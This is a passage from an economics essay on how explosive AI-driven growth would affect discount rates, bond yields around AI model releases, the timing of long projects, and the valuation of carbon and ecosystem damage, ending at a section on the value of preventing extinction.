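where C is the highest level of consumption per person that the planet can support. Growth is close to g while consumption is low, falls to half of g when consumption reaches half the ceiling, and eventually approaches zero.

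If the ceiling is 100 times present consumption and g is 2%, consumption reaches half the ceiling after about 230 years. By then the discount rate has fallen from about 5% to 3%, and a fixed payoff at that date is worth about four times as much as under steady growth. A fixed payoff is worth more at every horizon because consumption never exceeds its steady-growth path, but the gain is only 2% for a payoff in 40 years and 13% for one in 100 years.

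The American data don't show where the ceiling is, because consumption grew almost exponentially from 1889 to 2009. The paper estimates that a slowdown would be noticeable only once consumption was above about a tenth of the ceiling, and infers that consumption will not reach half the ceiling until at least 100 years after 2009.

The precautionary effect also fades over time if the ceiling is known, because consumption ends up at the same level whatever happens along the way, but it persists if the ceiling itself is uncertain. If consumption is equally likely to level off at 10 or 1,000 times its present level, payoffs after that point are worth 50 times as much as they would be with a certain plateau at 100. Nearly all of that value comes from the lower ceiling. The crossover with steady growth comes after about 130 years, instead of 230 with the certain plateau.

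### Which horizons are sensitive to the explosion?

The next table combines uncertainty with a plateau. It gives the value of a fixed payoff as a percentage of its value under steady growth. In the columns with a plateau, consumption follows the 50-year hyperbolic path until it has risen 100-fold, then stops growing.

| Years until payoff | Certain explosion, no plateau | Certain explosion, plateau | 10% chance, no plateau | 10% chance, plateau |
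|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 95% | 95% | 99.5% | 99.5% |
| 20 | 80% | 80% | 98% | 98% |
| 40 | 20% | 20% | 92% | 92% |
| 100 | 0% | 0.5% | 90% | 90% |
| 200 | 0% | 30% | 90% | 93% |
| 300 | 0% | 1,628% | 90% | 253% |

The growth path hardly matters for payoffs within about ten years. For payoffs about 20 years to two centuries away, the probability of an explosion matters most. A 50% chance of the hyperbolic path would reduce the value of a 40-year payoff by 40%, whereas a 10% chance would reduce it by 8%. Whether consumption later becomes infinite or stops growing at 100 times its present level makes little difference over most of this range.

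For payoffs more than about 230 years away, the plateau matters more than the explosion before it. With a 10% chance of an explosion followed by a plateau, that future accounts for about two thirds of the value of a payoff 300 years away. This is another example of Weitzman's result, because the plateau has the lowest long-run discount rate. At ρ = 1%, such distant payoffs are still worth very little in either case. But if ρ is zero, a payoff on the plateau is worth a ten-thousandth of its face value no matter how late it arrives, so a benefit that lasts long enough could justify almost any cost.

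## Do bond yields show that investors expect an explosion?

Inflation-protected government bonds make fixed real payments, so their prices should fall and their yields rise if investors expect growth to explode. Yields are far below the levels that a confident forecast of explosive growth would imply, and they have tended to fall when AI companies release new models. But low and falling yields do not clearly show that investors doubt an explosion, because in some economic models AI speeds up growth while interest rates fall.

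### Why both riches and extinction should raise yields

People have less reason to save today if they expect to be much richer, or dead, in 20 years. Chow and colleagues argue that in both cases fewer people want to lend, so real interest rates rise until lending becomes attractive again. In the Ramsey rule, the expectation of riches raises the growth rate g, and the risk of extinction adds to the discount rate ρ. A high yield could therefore reflect either belief.

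Chow and colleagues prefer bonds to shares as evidence because faster growth could raise or lower share prices, and because unlisted companies might earn the profits. They also restrict the argument to long-term interest rates, because over a few years higher rates can accompany slower growth, as when a central bank raises rates and slows the economy.

To test the argument, the 2023 version of their paper combines yields on inflation-protected bonds with professional forecasts for 89 countries. When forecasters raised their ten-year growth forecast by one percentage point, real interest rates rose by about 0.5 points on average, with estimates ranging from 0.2 to 1. In theory, the rise in rates per point of expected growth equals θ. The average of about 0.5 is at the low end of the range economists use for θ, perhaps because errors in the data weaken the measured relationship.

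Even if real rates rise by only half a point for each point of expected growth, an increase in expected growth from 2% to 30% would raise them by about 15 points. That extrapolates far beyond the main regressions, which, to avoid outliers, exclude cases in which the growth forecast changed by more than half a point between surveys. Changes in growth forecasts also explain at most a tenth of the variation in rate changes, so other influences could easily hide a small change in expected growth.

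According to Andrews and Farboodi, the June 2026 revision again finds that countries' medium-term real rates rise with both expected and actual growth. Some earlier studies, many of which used short-term rates, found a weak or negative relationship.

Nobody has observed how interest rates behave when a whole society expects extinction, so the evidence comes from individuals whose own expected lifespan changed. In Malawi, people saved more and spent more on education when a new AIDS treatment raised life expectancy. Americans who learned early that they carried the gene for Huntington's disease, which shortens life, were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college.

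### Yields fall when AI companies release new models

If AI progress made investors expect an explosion sooner, yields should rise on news of that progress. Andrews and Farboodi tested this using 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 when Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. US government bond yields fell around these dates, by an average of more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities, and were still lower six weeks later. The decline usually began 10 to 15 trading days before the release, perhaps because some outsiders had already tried the model.

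Many other events move bond yields. In addition, 16 of the 30 dates fall in 2025, so the periods around them overlap. Andrews and Farboodi used a regression to separate the overlapping effects and then checked whether chance could explain the result. One test replaced the real dates with 5,000 sets of random dates from the same years. Another kept the real dates but shifted the yield data by up to 199 trading days in either direction.

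Over a window of 15 trading days on each side of a release, a result this extreme would occur by chance about 4% of the time in the first test and 8% in the second, after correcting for the number of bonds examined. With 30 days on each side, these probabilities rose to 13% and 15%. This is moderately strong evidence that yields fall around releases, but weaker evidence that the decline lasts.

The pattern is clearer when the releases are split by how forecasts of AI progress changed around them. On the forecasting website Metaculus, the median predicted date for the first general AI system moved earlier around 17 releases and later around 13. Yields fell significantly only around the 17 releases where the date moved earlier. For these, the random-date test gave probabilities of 0.7% for the shorter window and 4% for the longer one.

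If slower progress had the opposite effect, yields should have risen around the other 13 releases, but they did not. Andrews and Farboodi suggest that these releases may not have been bad news overall. Metaculus forecasters' probability of human-level AI by 2040 still rose by an average of 0.5 percentage points around these releases, compared with 1.3 points around the other 17.

Andrews and Farboodi translated the declines into changes in beliefs using a model in which everyone's consumption grows at the same rate. With θ at 2, the average release reduced expected growth by 0.049 percentage points a year, or reduced the yearly probability of doom or bliss by 0.098 points. Over 30 releases, these add up to 1.47 and 2.93 points.

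Both totals are hard to believe. A fall of 1.47 points would mean that AI progress had cut investors' growth forecasts by most of the 2% they might otherwise have expected. A fall of 2.93 points is possible only if, before ChatGPT came out, investors put the chance of doom or bliss at 2.93% a year or more, which amounts to nearly 60% over 30 years. Doom or bliss also cannot be the whole explanation, because ordinary bonds rose in price relative to inflation-protected bonds of the same maturity, and a change in either probability would not have affected their relative price.

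### Open models have had the opposite effect

All the models in that sample were closed, meaning their developers kept the trained parameters private. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2025) added open models, whose parameters anyone can download, for a total of 24 closed and 23 open releases. Yields on 30-year government bonds fell by 0.13 to 0.18 percentage points around closed releases but rose by 0.11 to 0.15 points around open ones. Across all 47 releases, the effect was close to zero.

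Open models tend to be less capable, and many come from Chinese companies, but neither difference explained the pattern. The pattern may arise because open models encourage many more firms to build their own AI systems, which increases the demand for loans. Investors may also expect open and closed models to benefit different people.

The evidence is stronger for the decline in yields around closed releases than for the rise around open ones. In some of Björkegren's tests, the rise was hard to distinguish from the general upward trend in yields. Andrews and Farboodi also report similar results after adding releases from Meta and DeepSeek, whose main models were open. Still, if the effects of open and closed releases largely cancel out, the totals of 1.47 and 2.93 points greatly overstate how much AI news has changed investors' beliefs.

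### AI news does not explain the rise in real rates since 2020

Real interest rates have risen this decade, which could suggest that investors expect faster growth. Economists study such long-run changes through the natural rate of interest, the short-term real rate that would prevail once temporary disturbances had passed. This rate has risen by roughly one percentage point in the United States since 2020, and Christensen and Rudebusch (2026) examined why in *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r∗?*.

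They used four models to estimate from bond prices the real short-term rate that investors expect five to ten years ahead, excluding the extra return they demand for the risk of holding long-term bonds. Then they added up the changes in this rate over three-day windows around different kinds of news. The table gives the average change across the four models, from each estimate's low point in 2020 or 2021 to September 2025.

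| Days included | Change in the natural rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| All days | +1.16 |
| Around news about government deficits | +0.23 |
| Around AI model releases | −0.28 |
| Around Federal Reserve meetings | −0.23 |

AI releases therefore made the increase smaller, and most of it remains unexplained. Three-day windows are less likely to include unrelated news than the longer windows Andrews and Farboodi used. But they would miss a gradual change in beliefs, for example as investors watched companies adopt AI.

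Only part of the fall in yields around AI releases reflects lower expected interest rates. The inflation-protected yield for years five to ten fell by about 0.63 percentage points in total during the AI windows, while the four estimates of the natural rate fell by 0.23 to 0.35 points. The rest came from a smaller reward for risk and illiquidity. Similarly, in *Does AI Raise or Lower Neutral Rates*, the investment firm PIMCO uses a Federal Reserve model and attributes about half of the decline in long-term yields around AI releases to a smaller reward for holding long-term bonds.

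### Central bankers disagree about AI and the natural rate

Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr expects AI to raise the natural rate of interest, because firms will need more capital and households will save less if they expect higher wages. He has modestly raised his estimate of the rate. Kevin Warsh, the Fed's chair, and Stephen Miran, a former governor, argue instead that AI will cut production costs and inflation, which would allow the Fed to keep interest rates lower.

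Krugman, in *No, AI Doesn't Justify Lower Interest Rates*, accepts that AI could reduce production costs but rejects the conclusion that this justifies lower interest rates. Lower inflation can justify a lower nominal interest rate without any change in the real rate. Firms and households may also spend in anticipation of AI's benefits before it raises output, which would push real rates up. The last technology boom offers some support for this view, since real rates were high in the mid-to-late 1990s, according to the Kenan Institute's *Balancing Growth and Inflation in an AI-Fueled Economy* (2026).

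In *Panel Discussion on Long-term R* (2026), the Bank of England economist Ambrogio Cesa-Bianchi says that AI's effect on long-run rates depends largely on whether it raises productivity growth temporarily or permanently. A temporary boost would leave long-run rates largely unchanged even if it made people permanently richer. He cites research by Ostry, Vicquéry and Zaratiegui on earnings announcements by seven large American technology companies. Good news raised share prices and inflation but left long-term real yields roughly flat, which is consistent with a temporary boost.

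### How faster growth could lower interest rates

The g in the Ramsey rule is the consumption growth of the people who buy bonds, and they may not share in the growth of the economy. Inequality alone does not stop faster growth from raising interest rates. In a standard model that Chow and colleagues discuss, the risk that individuals will lose income lowers the interest rate by the same amount whatever the growth rate. Growth lowers the rate only if it makes bond buyers poorer or less secure.

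In the economist Caleb Maresca's 2026 model, featured on Marginal Revolution, the safe rate falls to near zero despite growth of 11% a year, while the extra return on shares rises from 6% to more than 20%. Andrews and Farboodi explain that AI shifts wealth towards people who own risky assets. Those who rely on wages and hold safe bonds may see their consumption fall, so they value the bonds more.

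Under the Ramsey rule, with ρ at 1% and θ at 2, bond buyers' consumption would need to fall by 0.5% a year for the safe rate to be zero. If bond buyers shared fully in growth of 11%, the rate would be 23%. At a rate near zero, shareholders who expected to get rich would want to borrow, and their borrowing would push the rate back up unless the riskiness of shares or limits on borrowing held them back.

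Maresca's earlier paper, *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025), reaches the opposite result. In that model, a household's wealth when transformative AI arrives determines its share of the new AI labour, so households compete to build up wealth beforehand. This competition raises one-year interest rates to between 10% and 16%, compared with about 3% without it.

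In this model, a rush to save raises interest rates. Households accept a low rent on their capital because owning it also helps them secure future AI labour. Someone who lends money instead of buying capital gives up that advantage, so they demand a higher interest rate.

In both models, people worry about being left behind, but they protect themselves with different assets. If safe bonds offer protection, investors accept a lower yield, but if only capital does, people compete to borrow money to buy it and yields rise.

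In Chen's displacement model, a 1% yearly chance of a singularity lowers the safe rate by about 2.2 percentage points. A rise of 0.05 percentage points in that chance would therefore lower yields by 0.1 points, about as much as they fell around the average AI release. Such declines imply implausibly large changes in beliefs if everyone shares in growth, but only a small change if bond buyers expect to lose.

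### Richer savers and safer governments

Yields could also fall without anyone becoming poorer. Andrews and Farboodi describe a 2026 model by the economist Ricardo Caballero in which most of the gains from AI go to wealthy households, who save a larger share of what they receive. The extra saving lowers interest rates, and low rates support high share prices and more investment in AI.

Share prices provide a rough test of explanations that depend on shareholders becoming richer. Andrews and Farboodi found no clear change in the S&P 500 or in the shares of the chipmaker Nvidia around AI releases. This counts somewhat against Caballero's explanation and Maresca's 2026 model. But the gains could have gone to owners of companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, whose shares were not publicly traded at the time.

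Howard Kung, Hanno Lustig and James Paron argue instead that faster growth would improve the public finances, making US government debt safer and lowering its yield. If so, the cost of insuring against a US government default should also have fallen around AI releases, but Andrews and Farboodi found that it moved little. Christensen and Rudebusch's finding that expected interest rates fell, as well as the reward for risk, is further evidence that safer debt is not the full explanation.

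### Could investors simply be wrong?

Bond investors may have underestimated how much AI could change the economy. In *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (Mercatus Center, 2026), Halperin, one of Chow's co-authors, discusses why interest rates do not yet reflect Silicon Valley's growth expectations.

Chow and colleagues offer some evidence that investors forecast growth well. In the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada, higher real yields tended to precede faster growth over the next 10, 15 or 20 years. But the four economies tend to grow together and the periods overlap, so the evidence amounts to only a few independent observations. None of the periods includes a growth explosion, and investors who can predict whether growth will be 2% or 3% may still be bad at predicting growth of 30%.

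An investor who disagreed with the market could bet against long-term bonds. If the yield on a 30-year bond with a single payment at maturity rose by three percentage points, the bond's price would fall by nearly 60%. But the bet pays only when other investors change their minds. If that happened shortly before an explosion, the winner might have little use for the money or, if extinction followed, no time to spend it. Investors therefore have less incentive than usual to correct a mistaken price.

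Investors probably aren't ignoring AI entirely, since yields seem to move when new AI models are released. But they could still be wrong about how much AI will matter, or about who will benefit.

### How large a chance could today's yields hide?

The benchmark Ramsey rate of 5%, which assumes no explosion, is more than twice the British real yields of June 2026 (1.7% over 10 years and 2.2% over 30). We can therefore learn little from the level of yields about whether investors expect an explosion unless we know what yields would be without AI.

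The *increase* in yields that the prospect of an explosion should cause is easier to calculate. If the probability of an explosion before a bond matures is p, that prospect lowers the bond's price by at most a fraction p, so the yield on a bond maturing in T years rises by at most −ln(1−p)/T. With θ at 2, the increase would be close to this maximum if an explosion meant a tenfold rise in bond buyers' consumption by the maturity date, and would equal it if an explosion meant extinction.

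| Chance before the bond matures | Largest rise in 10-year yield (percentage points) | Largest rise in 30-year yield (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| 10% | 1.1 | 0.4 |
| 25% | 2.9 | 1.0 |
| 50% | 6.9 | 2.3 |

If investors thought there was a 50% chance of such an explosion within ten years and expected to share in the gains, the British 10-year yield of 1.7% would imply a yield without AI of about −5%, which is very hard to believe.

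A more distant explosion is much harder to detect. The actual 30-year yield of 2.2% is consistent with a 19% chance of an explosion within 30 years if the yield would be 1.5% without AI, but with no chance if it would be 2.2% anyway. Christensen and Rudebusch's four estimates of the natural rate differ by about one percentage point, and an error of that size in estimating the 30-year yield without AI would be equivalent to a 26% chance of an explosion.

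The 50-year hyperbolic path would barely raise bond yields if investors thought it unlikely. With ρ at 1% and θ at 2, investors who were certain of it would demand a 10-year yield of 5.5% and a 30-year yield of 7.1%, compared with 5% under steady growth. If they gave it a 10% chance, the yields would be only 0.05 and 0.16 percentage points above 5%. The 0.16-point rise is about the size of the movements Björkegren found around a single model release.

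All these limits assume that bond buyers would share in the gains. If they expected an explosion to make them poorer, a higher chance of one would lower yields, and even a yield near zero would be compatible with widespread belief that one was coming. Evidence about who owns AI companies and who expects to lose income to AI would therefore help more in interpreting the bond market than precise yield data would.

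## Should long projects and climate measures start now or later?

Faster growth also affects when a long project should begin. A project that starts later can use better tools and finish earlier than one started now, but waiting also has drawbacks, and some climate damage can't be undone even if the world becomes much richer.

### The wait calculation

In a 1944 story by A. E. van Vogt, travellers spend 500 years flying to Alpha Centauri and find it already settled by people who left later in faster ships. Kennedy (2006), in *Interstellar Travel*, worked out how to avoid this, using the example of a voyage to Barnard's Star, six light years away. At ten times the speed of NASA's New Horizons probe, the trip would take about 12,000 years, according to the space blog Centauri Dreams. If the fastest possible speed doubles every century, travellers would arrive soonest by waiting about 635 years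 and then making the trip in 145, according to Futility Closet's *The Incentive Trap* (2020).

The same reasoning applies to any project that keeps the technology it starts with. Suppose a project would take W years with today's technology, and capability in year t is v(t) times today's level. A project that starts in year t finishes in year

t + W/v(t)

Waiting one more year delays the start by a year. It also shortens the project by its current duration, W/v(t), times the growth rate of capability, g(t). Waiting stops paying when these two effects are equal:

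W/v(t) = 1/g(t)

So the best time to start is when the time the project would still take equals 1 divided by the growth rate of capability.

If capability grows by 2% a year, 1/g is 50 years. A project that would take 100 years at today's capability should therefore start in about year 35, when capability has doubled, and will finish in about year 85. A project ten times as large should start 115 years later and would also take 50 years.

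Kennedy wrote in a comment on Centauri Dreams that his method also covers accelerating growth. On a hyperbolic path with ε = 0.5 and t* = 100, growth also starts at 2%. In year 50, capability is four times today's level, so the project would take 25 years. Growth has by then reached 4% a year, and 1/0.04 is also 25, so the project should start in year 50 and finish in year 75.

| Start year | Finish year, steady growth | Finish year, hyperbolic growth |
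|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 20 | 87 | 84 |
| 35 | 85 | 77 |
| 50 | 87 | 75 |
| 70 | 95 | 79 |

If growth will accelerate, it is worth waiting longer to start a long project, but planning for the wrong growth path delays completion only slightly. Someone who waits until year 50 for an acceleration that never comes, while growth continues at 2%, finishes only two years later than they would have under the best plan for steady growth.

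Short projects should start immediately. *Relativistic Generalization of the Incentive Trap of Interstellar Travel* (Heller 2017) found that the top speed of vehicles rose by an average of 4.72% a year between an 1804 steam locomotive and the Voyager 1 probe. At that rate, waiting for faster vehicles cannot bring forward the arrival of any trip that already takes less than about 22 years (1/g, where g is the continuous growth rate). A trip that would take 100 years if it left today should leave in 33 years instead, and would then arrive 55 years from now.

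The rule works only if ε is below 1. On the 50-year path with ε = 1, a 100-year project started in year t finishes in year 100 − t, so waiting keeps helping until the singularity. With ε = 2 and t* = 25, the rule gives the worst possible start date. A 20-year project started today finishes in year 20, but one started in year 21, when the rule is satisfied, finishes in year 29. When feedback is this strong, the only sensible choices are to start now or wait for the singularity, and waiting relies on the part of the model that hardly anyone takes literally.

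### When waiting is a mistake

A research programme can usually replace its equipment as it goes along, which removes the reason to wait. If the 100-year project started now and could use each improvement as it arrived, it would finish in 55 years under steady growth and 50 on the hyperbolic path, 25 to 30 years sooner than under the best plan that involves waiting.

*The Effects of Moore's Law and Slacking on Large Computations* (Gottbrath, Bailin and colleagues, 1999) applies the wait calculation to researchers who buy one computer and keep it. If computing power per dollar doubles every 18 months, they should immediately start any calculation that would take less than 26 months on a current machine. For a 41-month calculation, they could take a year off, buy a faster machine and still finish three months early. *Simulations* (2012), an article on the same problem, calls it somewhat unrealistic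 to assume that nobody upgrades the computer.

Waiting also fails when the work produces the progress being waited for. As a reader of Centauri Dreams pointed out, if everyone waited for faster computers, the sales that pay for developing them would collapse. The same reader had once run a year-long calculation on a $100,000 machine. A $400 home computer could later do it in two hours, but writing and testing the program had taught him things he would not otherwise have learned. A programme to develop fusion power or make AI safe may be the main source of progress in its own field, in which case postponing it would slow that progress.

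Technology can't shorten some steps, such as growing a forest or following patients for 20 years. Suppose such steps take up 30 of a project's 100 years. If the whole project waits for the best start date on the hyperbolic path, it finishes in year 94, a gain of only 6 years. But if people can do these steps first and start them today, they can do the rest with the technology of year 30 and finish in year 64. The prospect of much better technology is therefore a reason to start these steps early.

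Growth could also stop. If capability followed the hyperbolic path for 20 years and then stayed constant, a project still delayed until year 50 would finish in year 114, which is 14 years later than if it had started today. A planner who noticed the slowdown in year 30 and started then would finish in year 94.

Finally, the rule depends only on when a project finishes. It leaves out the benefits that arrive and the harm that builds up before then, both of which matter for energy and climate policy.

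### When to build a power plant

A power plant keeps most of its original technology, like a spaceship, but it earns money every year once it is running. Suppose it costs C to build, this cost falls by a fraction d each year, and the discount rate is r. Waiting a year saves (r + d) × C and gives up a year's net revenue, R. The plant is worth building now if

R > (r + d) × C

Suppose a plant costs 100 to build and would earn 12 a year. If the discount rate is 5% and construction costs are falling by 3% a year, waiting a year saves 8 and loses 12, so the owner should build now. In year 25 of the 50-year hyperbolic path, the discount rate is 9%. If AI is also cutting construction costs by 10% a year, waiting a year saves 19 and still loses 12, so the owner should wait.

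Obsolescence leads to the same condition. If cheaper new plants push down the price of electricity by d a year, the old plant's total revenue is worth R/(r + d), which is 150 in the first case and 63 in the second, against a cost of 100. But if faster growth raises demand for electricity, R may rise enough to justify building immediately.

The owner can't recover the money once the plant is built, so waiting for information can be worthwhile. Suppose the two cases are equally likely and the owner will know within a year which is true. Building now gives an average gain of about 7. Waiting and then building only in the favourable case gives an average gain of about 23 in today's terms, even after losing a year's revenue. The benefit of keeping a choice open is called option value. It favours waiting when an investment is irreversible, but early action when delay risks irreversible harm.

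### How growth affects the social cost of carbon

The social cost of carbon is the harm, in today's money, from emitting one more tonne of carbon dioxide. Governments can compare it with the cost of preventing that tonne. American agencies used it for more than a decade, but an executive order at the start of Donald Trump's second term directed them to stop considering it, as Kemp and Van Doren (2025) explain in *How Should We Value the Future?*

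*The Social Cost of Carbon* (Kingdon, Rennels and colleagues, 2021) describes how economists estimate the damage from emitting one more tonne of carbon dioxide. They run a model of the climate and economy twice, once with a small amount of extra emissions, and add up the discounted difference in damage over two or three centuries. The US government's interim estimate in 2021 was $51 a tonne at a constant discount rate of 3%, but would have been about $121 at 2%.

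A larger economy tends to emit more and has more to lose from climate change, but its people are also richer, so the Ramsey rule discounts their losses more heavily. Kingdon and colleagues simulated thousands of futures, each with its own growth, emissions and temperature, and discounted the damage in each future using its own growth rate.

| Near-term discount rate | Rate linked to growth | Constant rate |
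|---|---|---|
| 3% | $61 | $194 |
| 2% | $168 | $1,557 |

The constant-rate estimates are so high because a few futures with extremely rich people dominate the average. Those people have a great deal to lose, and a constant rate values each dollar they lose as if they were no richer than anyone else. Removing the richest and poorest 1% of futures cuts the $1,557 estimate to $450, but hardly changes the estimates that link discounting to growth. The possibility of explosive growth would make this error much worse, since even a small chance of it could determine a constant-rate estimate.

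### Fixed damage and proportional damage

Whether faster growth raises or lowers the social cost of carbon depends on how damage changes as people get richer. Damage to a fixed number of old buildings might stay the same as incomes rise. Many models assume that damage at any given temperature is a percentage of output, so it doubles when output doubles. Dong and colleagues choose a case between these two by assuming that rich societies are less vulnerable. In their main calculation, damage relative to output falls by about 0.36% for each 1% rise in income, so total damage still rises by about 0.64%.

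To compare the three, suppose one tonne of carbon dioxide causes damage of 1 a year forever at today's income. With ρ at 1% and θ at 2, the 50-year hyperbolic path has these effects:

| Damage per 1% rise in income | Damage in year 40, steady growth | Same, hyperbolic | Damage in all years, steady growth | Same, hyperbolic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 0.135 | 0.027 | 20.0 | 14.8 |
| Rises by 0.64% | 0.226 | 0.075 | 26.9 | 18.4 |
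| Rises by 1% | 0.301 | 0.134 | 33.3 | 21.3 |

Acceleration lowers the cost in every row because the payoff sensitivity of avoiding damage is below θ. It reduces the value of fixed damage in year 40 by 80% and that of proportional damage by 55%. Over all years, however, proportional damage loses more of its value (36%) than fixed damage does (26%), because more of its value under steady growth comes from the distant future.

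Growth has less effect on proportional damage when θ is closer to 1. Kingdon and colleagues use a θ of 1.24 or 1.57 and find only a modest tendency for the social cost of carbon to fall as growth rises.

### A lower carbon price today and a higher one later

The calculation above leaves out the extra warming that a larger economy would cause. No published estimate of the social cost of carbon appears to use a growth path that becomes infinite at a finite date. The closest work is probably *AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows* (Ye, Tol and Wang, 2026), which adds AI to DICE, a widely used model of the climate and economy. In its fastest scenario, AI resembles an industrial revolution and growth in output per person reaches 4.1% a year by 2100, compared with 1.8% without AI.

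| | 2025 | 2050 | 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best carbon price, no AI | $69 | $132 | $356 |
| Best carbon price, fast AI growth | $36 | $105 | $557 |
| Social cost under weak policy, no AI | $84 | $166 | $492 |
| Social cost under weak policy, fast AI growth | $105 | $396 | $4,239 |

If governments follow the best policy, fast growth makes climate measures weaker at first and stricter later. It nearly halves today's carbon price and raises the price in 2100 by more than half. Emissions cuts become stricter than in the no-AI model only from about 2060, but they reach 100% by 2100 instead of 77%.

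Discounting explains only part of the lower price in 2025, because Ye and colleagues also assume that AI helps societies adapt, for instance through better flood warnings. In a milder scenario, in which growth settles at about 2.1%, the 2025 price is $53, so roughly half of the fall from $69 to $36 occurs with very little extra growth.

Under weak policy, by contrast, fast growth raises the social cost of carbon at every date. Emissions almost double by 2100, warming reaches 4.2°C instead of 3.4°C, and each extra tonne does more harm because damage rises steeply with temperature. Climate costs cancel about a quarter of the economic gains from AI, compared with about 1% under the best policy. Doing less now is therefore reasonable only if people do much more later.

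The optimal carbon price depends even more on how much harm warming does than on how fast AI makes the economy grow. With fast AI growth, the optimal price in 2025 is $19 under one alternative estimate of climate damage and $313 under another.

### Goods that do not grow with the economy

Explosive growth could multiply the number of cars and houses, but probably not the number of coral reefs. As market goods become plentiful, people will give up more of them to keep something that remains scarce. Economists call this the relative-price effect.

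Let c be consumption of market goods, E the quantity of some ecosystem service, and σ how easily people can substitute one for the other. With the standard function for such trade-offs, one more unit of the service is worth an amount of market goods proportional to (c/E)^(1/σ). Its relative value therefore grows at the rate

(growth of consumption − growth of the ecosystem service) / σ

If consumption grows by 2% a year, the ecosystem stays the same size and σ is 0.5, the ecosystem's relative value rises by 4% a year. If the ecosystem instead shrinks by 1% a year, its relative value rises by 6% a year.

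The next table gives the value in year 40, in market goods, of one unit of a constant ecosystem service that is worth 1 today. The discounted values assume that ecosystem services are a small part of total consumption.

| Substitutability σ | Value in year 40, steady growth | Same, hyperbolic | Discounted to today, steady growth | Same, hyperbolic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.5 | 2.2 | 0.20 | 0.06 |
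| 1 | 2.2 | 5 | 0.30 | 0.13 |
| 0.5 | 5.0 | 25 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 0.33 | 11 | 125 | 1.5 | 3.4 |

When σ is 0.5, the rise in relative value cancels the wealth effect, leaving only pure time preference. When σ is below 0.5, acceleration makes preserving the ecosystem more valuable today. The top rows apply to services that people can easily replace, such as natural water filtration that a treatment plant could do instead.

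Even a moderate share of such goods changes the results for climate policy. Suppose half of a tonne's damage in year 40 is a fixed loss of market goods and half is a loss of ecosystem services with σ at 0.5. The hyperbolic path then reduces the present value of the damage from 0.40 to 0.35, a fall of 13% instead of 80%. The main difficulty is estimating σ, because people's present choices are poor evidence of how they would trade reefs for consumer goods if they had five times as many goods.

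### Cheaper cuts later, lasting harm now

A richer world with better technology should find it easier to stop emitting carbon dioxide and remove it from the air. A discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, *New research climate mitigation is overlooked by EA*, argues that people in the 22nd century, much richer than today and already suffering from climate damage, would surely be able to decarbonise. If so, long-run forecasts that assume high emissions for centuries overstate the damage.

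The condition for building a power plant also applies to cutting emissions. Suppose it costs $1,000 to replace equipment that emits one tonne a year. At a discount rate of 5%, with costs falling by 3% a year, waiting a year saves $80, so replacing it now is worthwhile if the social cost of carbon is above $80 a tonne. If the discount rate is 9% and costs fall by 10% a year, the threshold rises to $190. Acceleration can therefore justify delaying expensive cuts, but cuts that already save money are worth making now in either case.

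But emissions today would still do harm even if carbon removal became cheap later. With proportional damage, the years after year 40 account for 30% of a tonne's total cost under steady growth and only 3% on the hyperbolic path. Removal could prevent only that share of the damage, even if it were free from year 40. In reality the late share would be larger, because the harm from each tonne grows as the planet warms, but removal still cannot compensate people for earlier floods or heatwaves.

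Removal might also come too late. According to *Will AGI arrive before the worst climate tipping points*, crossing a tipping point could cause changes that are hard to reverse on human timescales even with enormous resources. The post compares Metaculus's median forecast for human-level AI, which was 2033, with the earliest published dates for various tipping points. It puts a possible collapse of the Atlantic Ocean's main circulation between 2037 and 2055, but calls those dates particularly speculative. If AI arrived in 2033, it would have only about four years to transform the energy system before 2037, and the forecasts gave a 25% chance that it would arrive after 2045.

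Permanent losses of goods that people cannot easily replace have a high present value. Under steady growth and with σ at 0.5, an ecosystem service worth 1 a year today is worth 100 if it lasts forever, five times as much as a fixed payment of 1 a year. The service is still worth 100 if consumption follows the hyperbolic path and then levels off. A planner who expects AI to make decarbonisation cheap could therefore postpone costly cuts to emissions whose effects are reversible, but should still pay to protect species and ice sheets that no one could restore.

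### Does AI drive the discount rate to zero?

All the calculations so far imply that faster growth raises the discount rate on ordinary goods. Ayoki (2025), in *Artificially created scarcity*, instead claims that AI will drive the social discount rate to about zero by 2040. He recommends a zero rate for projects that bring benefits after 2050 and reduce climate risk, job losses or irreversible ecological damage.

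Ayoki changes the Ramsey rule to

r = ρ + θg − Ω

where Ω is the benefit of using AI to complete very long projects sooner, such as carbon removal and asteroid defence. He calibrates Ω so that by 2040 it equals the other two terms, which leaves a rate of 0.07%. In his slower AI scenario, the rate stays at 1.1%.

The benefit of finishing a carbon-removal project early belongs in that project's payoff. It does not make a dollar more valuable to people who will be richer anyway, and an analyst who also includes it in the discount rate counts it twice. The result also becomes harder to sustain as growth accelerates, because Ω would have to match the benchmark discount rate, which is 61% at 30% growth.

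Elsewhere in the paper, Ayoki sets ρ to zero on ethical grounds and argues that the discount rate then approaches zero because growth is bounded. But bounded growth can still be positive. If ρ is zero, consumption grows at 2% and θ is 2, the discount rate is 4%. It would reach zero only if consumption stopped growing.

Ayoki also concludes that governments should start 47 very long projects immediately, because AI will shorten the time they take to build. By the wait calculation, a project should start immediately only if it would take less than 1/g years, where g is the annual rate at which construction speeds improve. He reports average lead times of 27 to 35 years, so an immediate start makes sense if g is 2%, which makes 1/g 50 years. At 5%, 1/g is only 20 years and waiting would bring an earlier finish. Starting immediately could still make sense in that case if the work can adopt improvements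 along the way or the harm in the meantime is large.

He proposes testing his forecast against the yields on 50-year inflation-linked bonds. British yields in June 2026 implied an average rate of about 2.5% between 2036 and 2056. Part of that rate may pay investors for holding long bonds, but it does not suggest that they expect a rate of zero.

A zero rate can still be right for particular goods. The relative-price effect lowers the discount rate on a constant ecosystem service to

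ρ + θg − g/σ

which is zero at any growth rate if ρ is zero and σ is 1/θ. A planner with these values would give a hectare of irreplaceable forest in 2100 the same weight as one today, while discounting a fixed sum of money at 4% a year under steady 2% growth.

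## How does accelerating growth change the case for spending against extinction?

Preventing human extinction preserves all later well-being, so the wealth effect does not reduce its value as it does for a fixed amount of future consumption. Accelerating growth makes survival slightly more valuable, because the people who survive live better.

### Why growth does not discount survival

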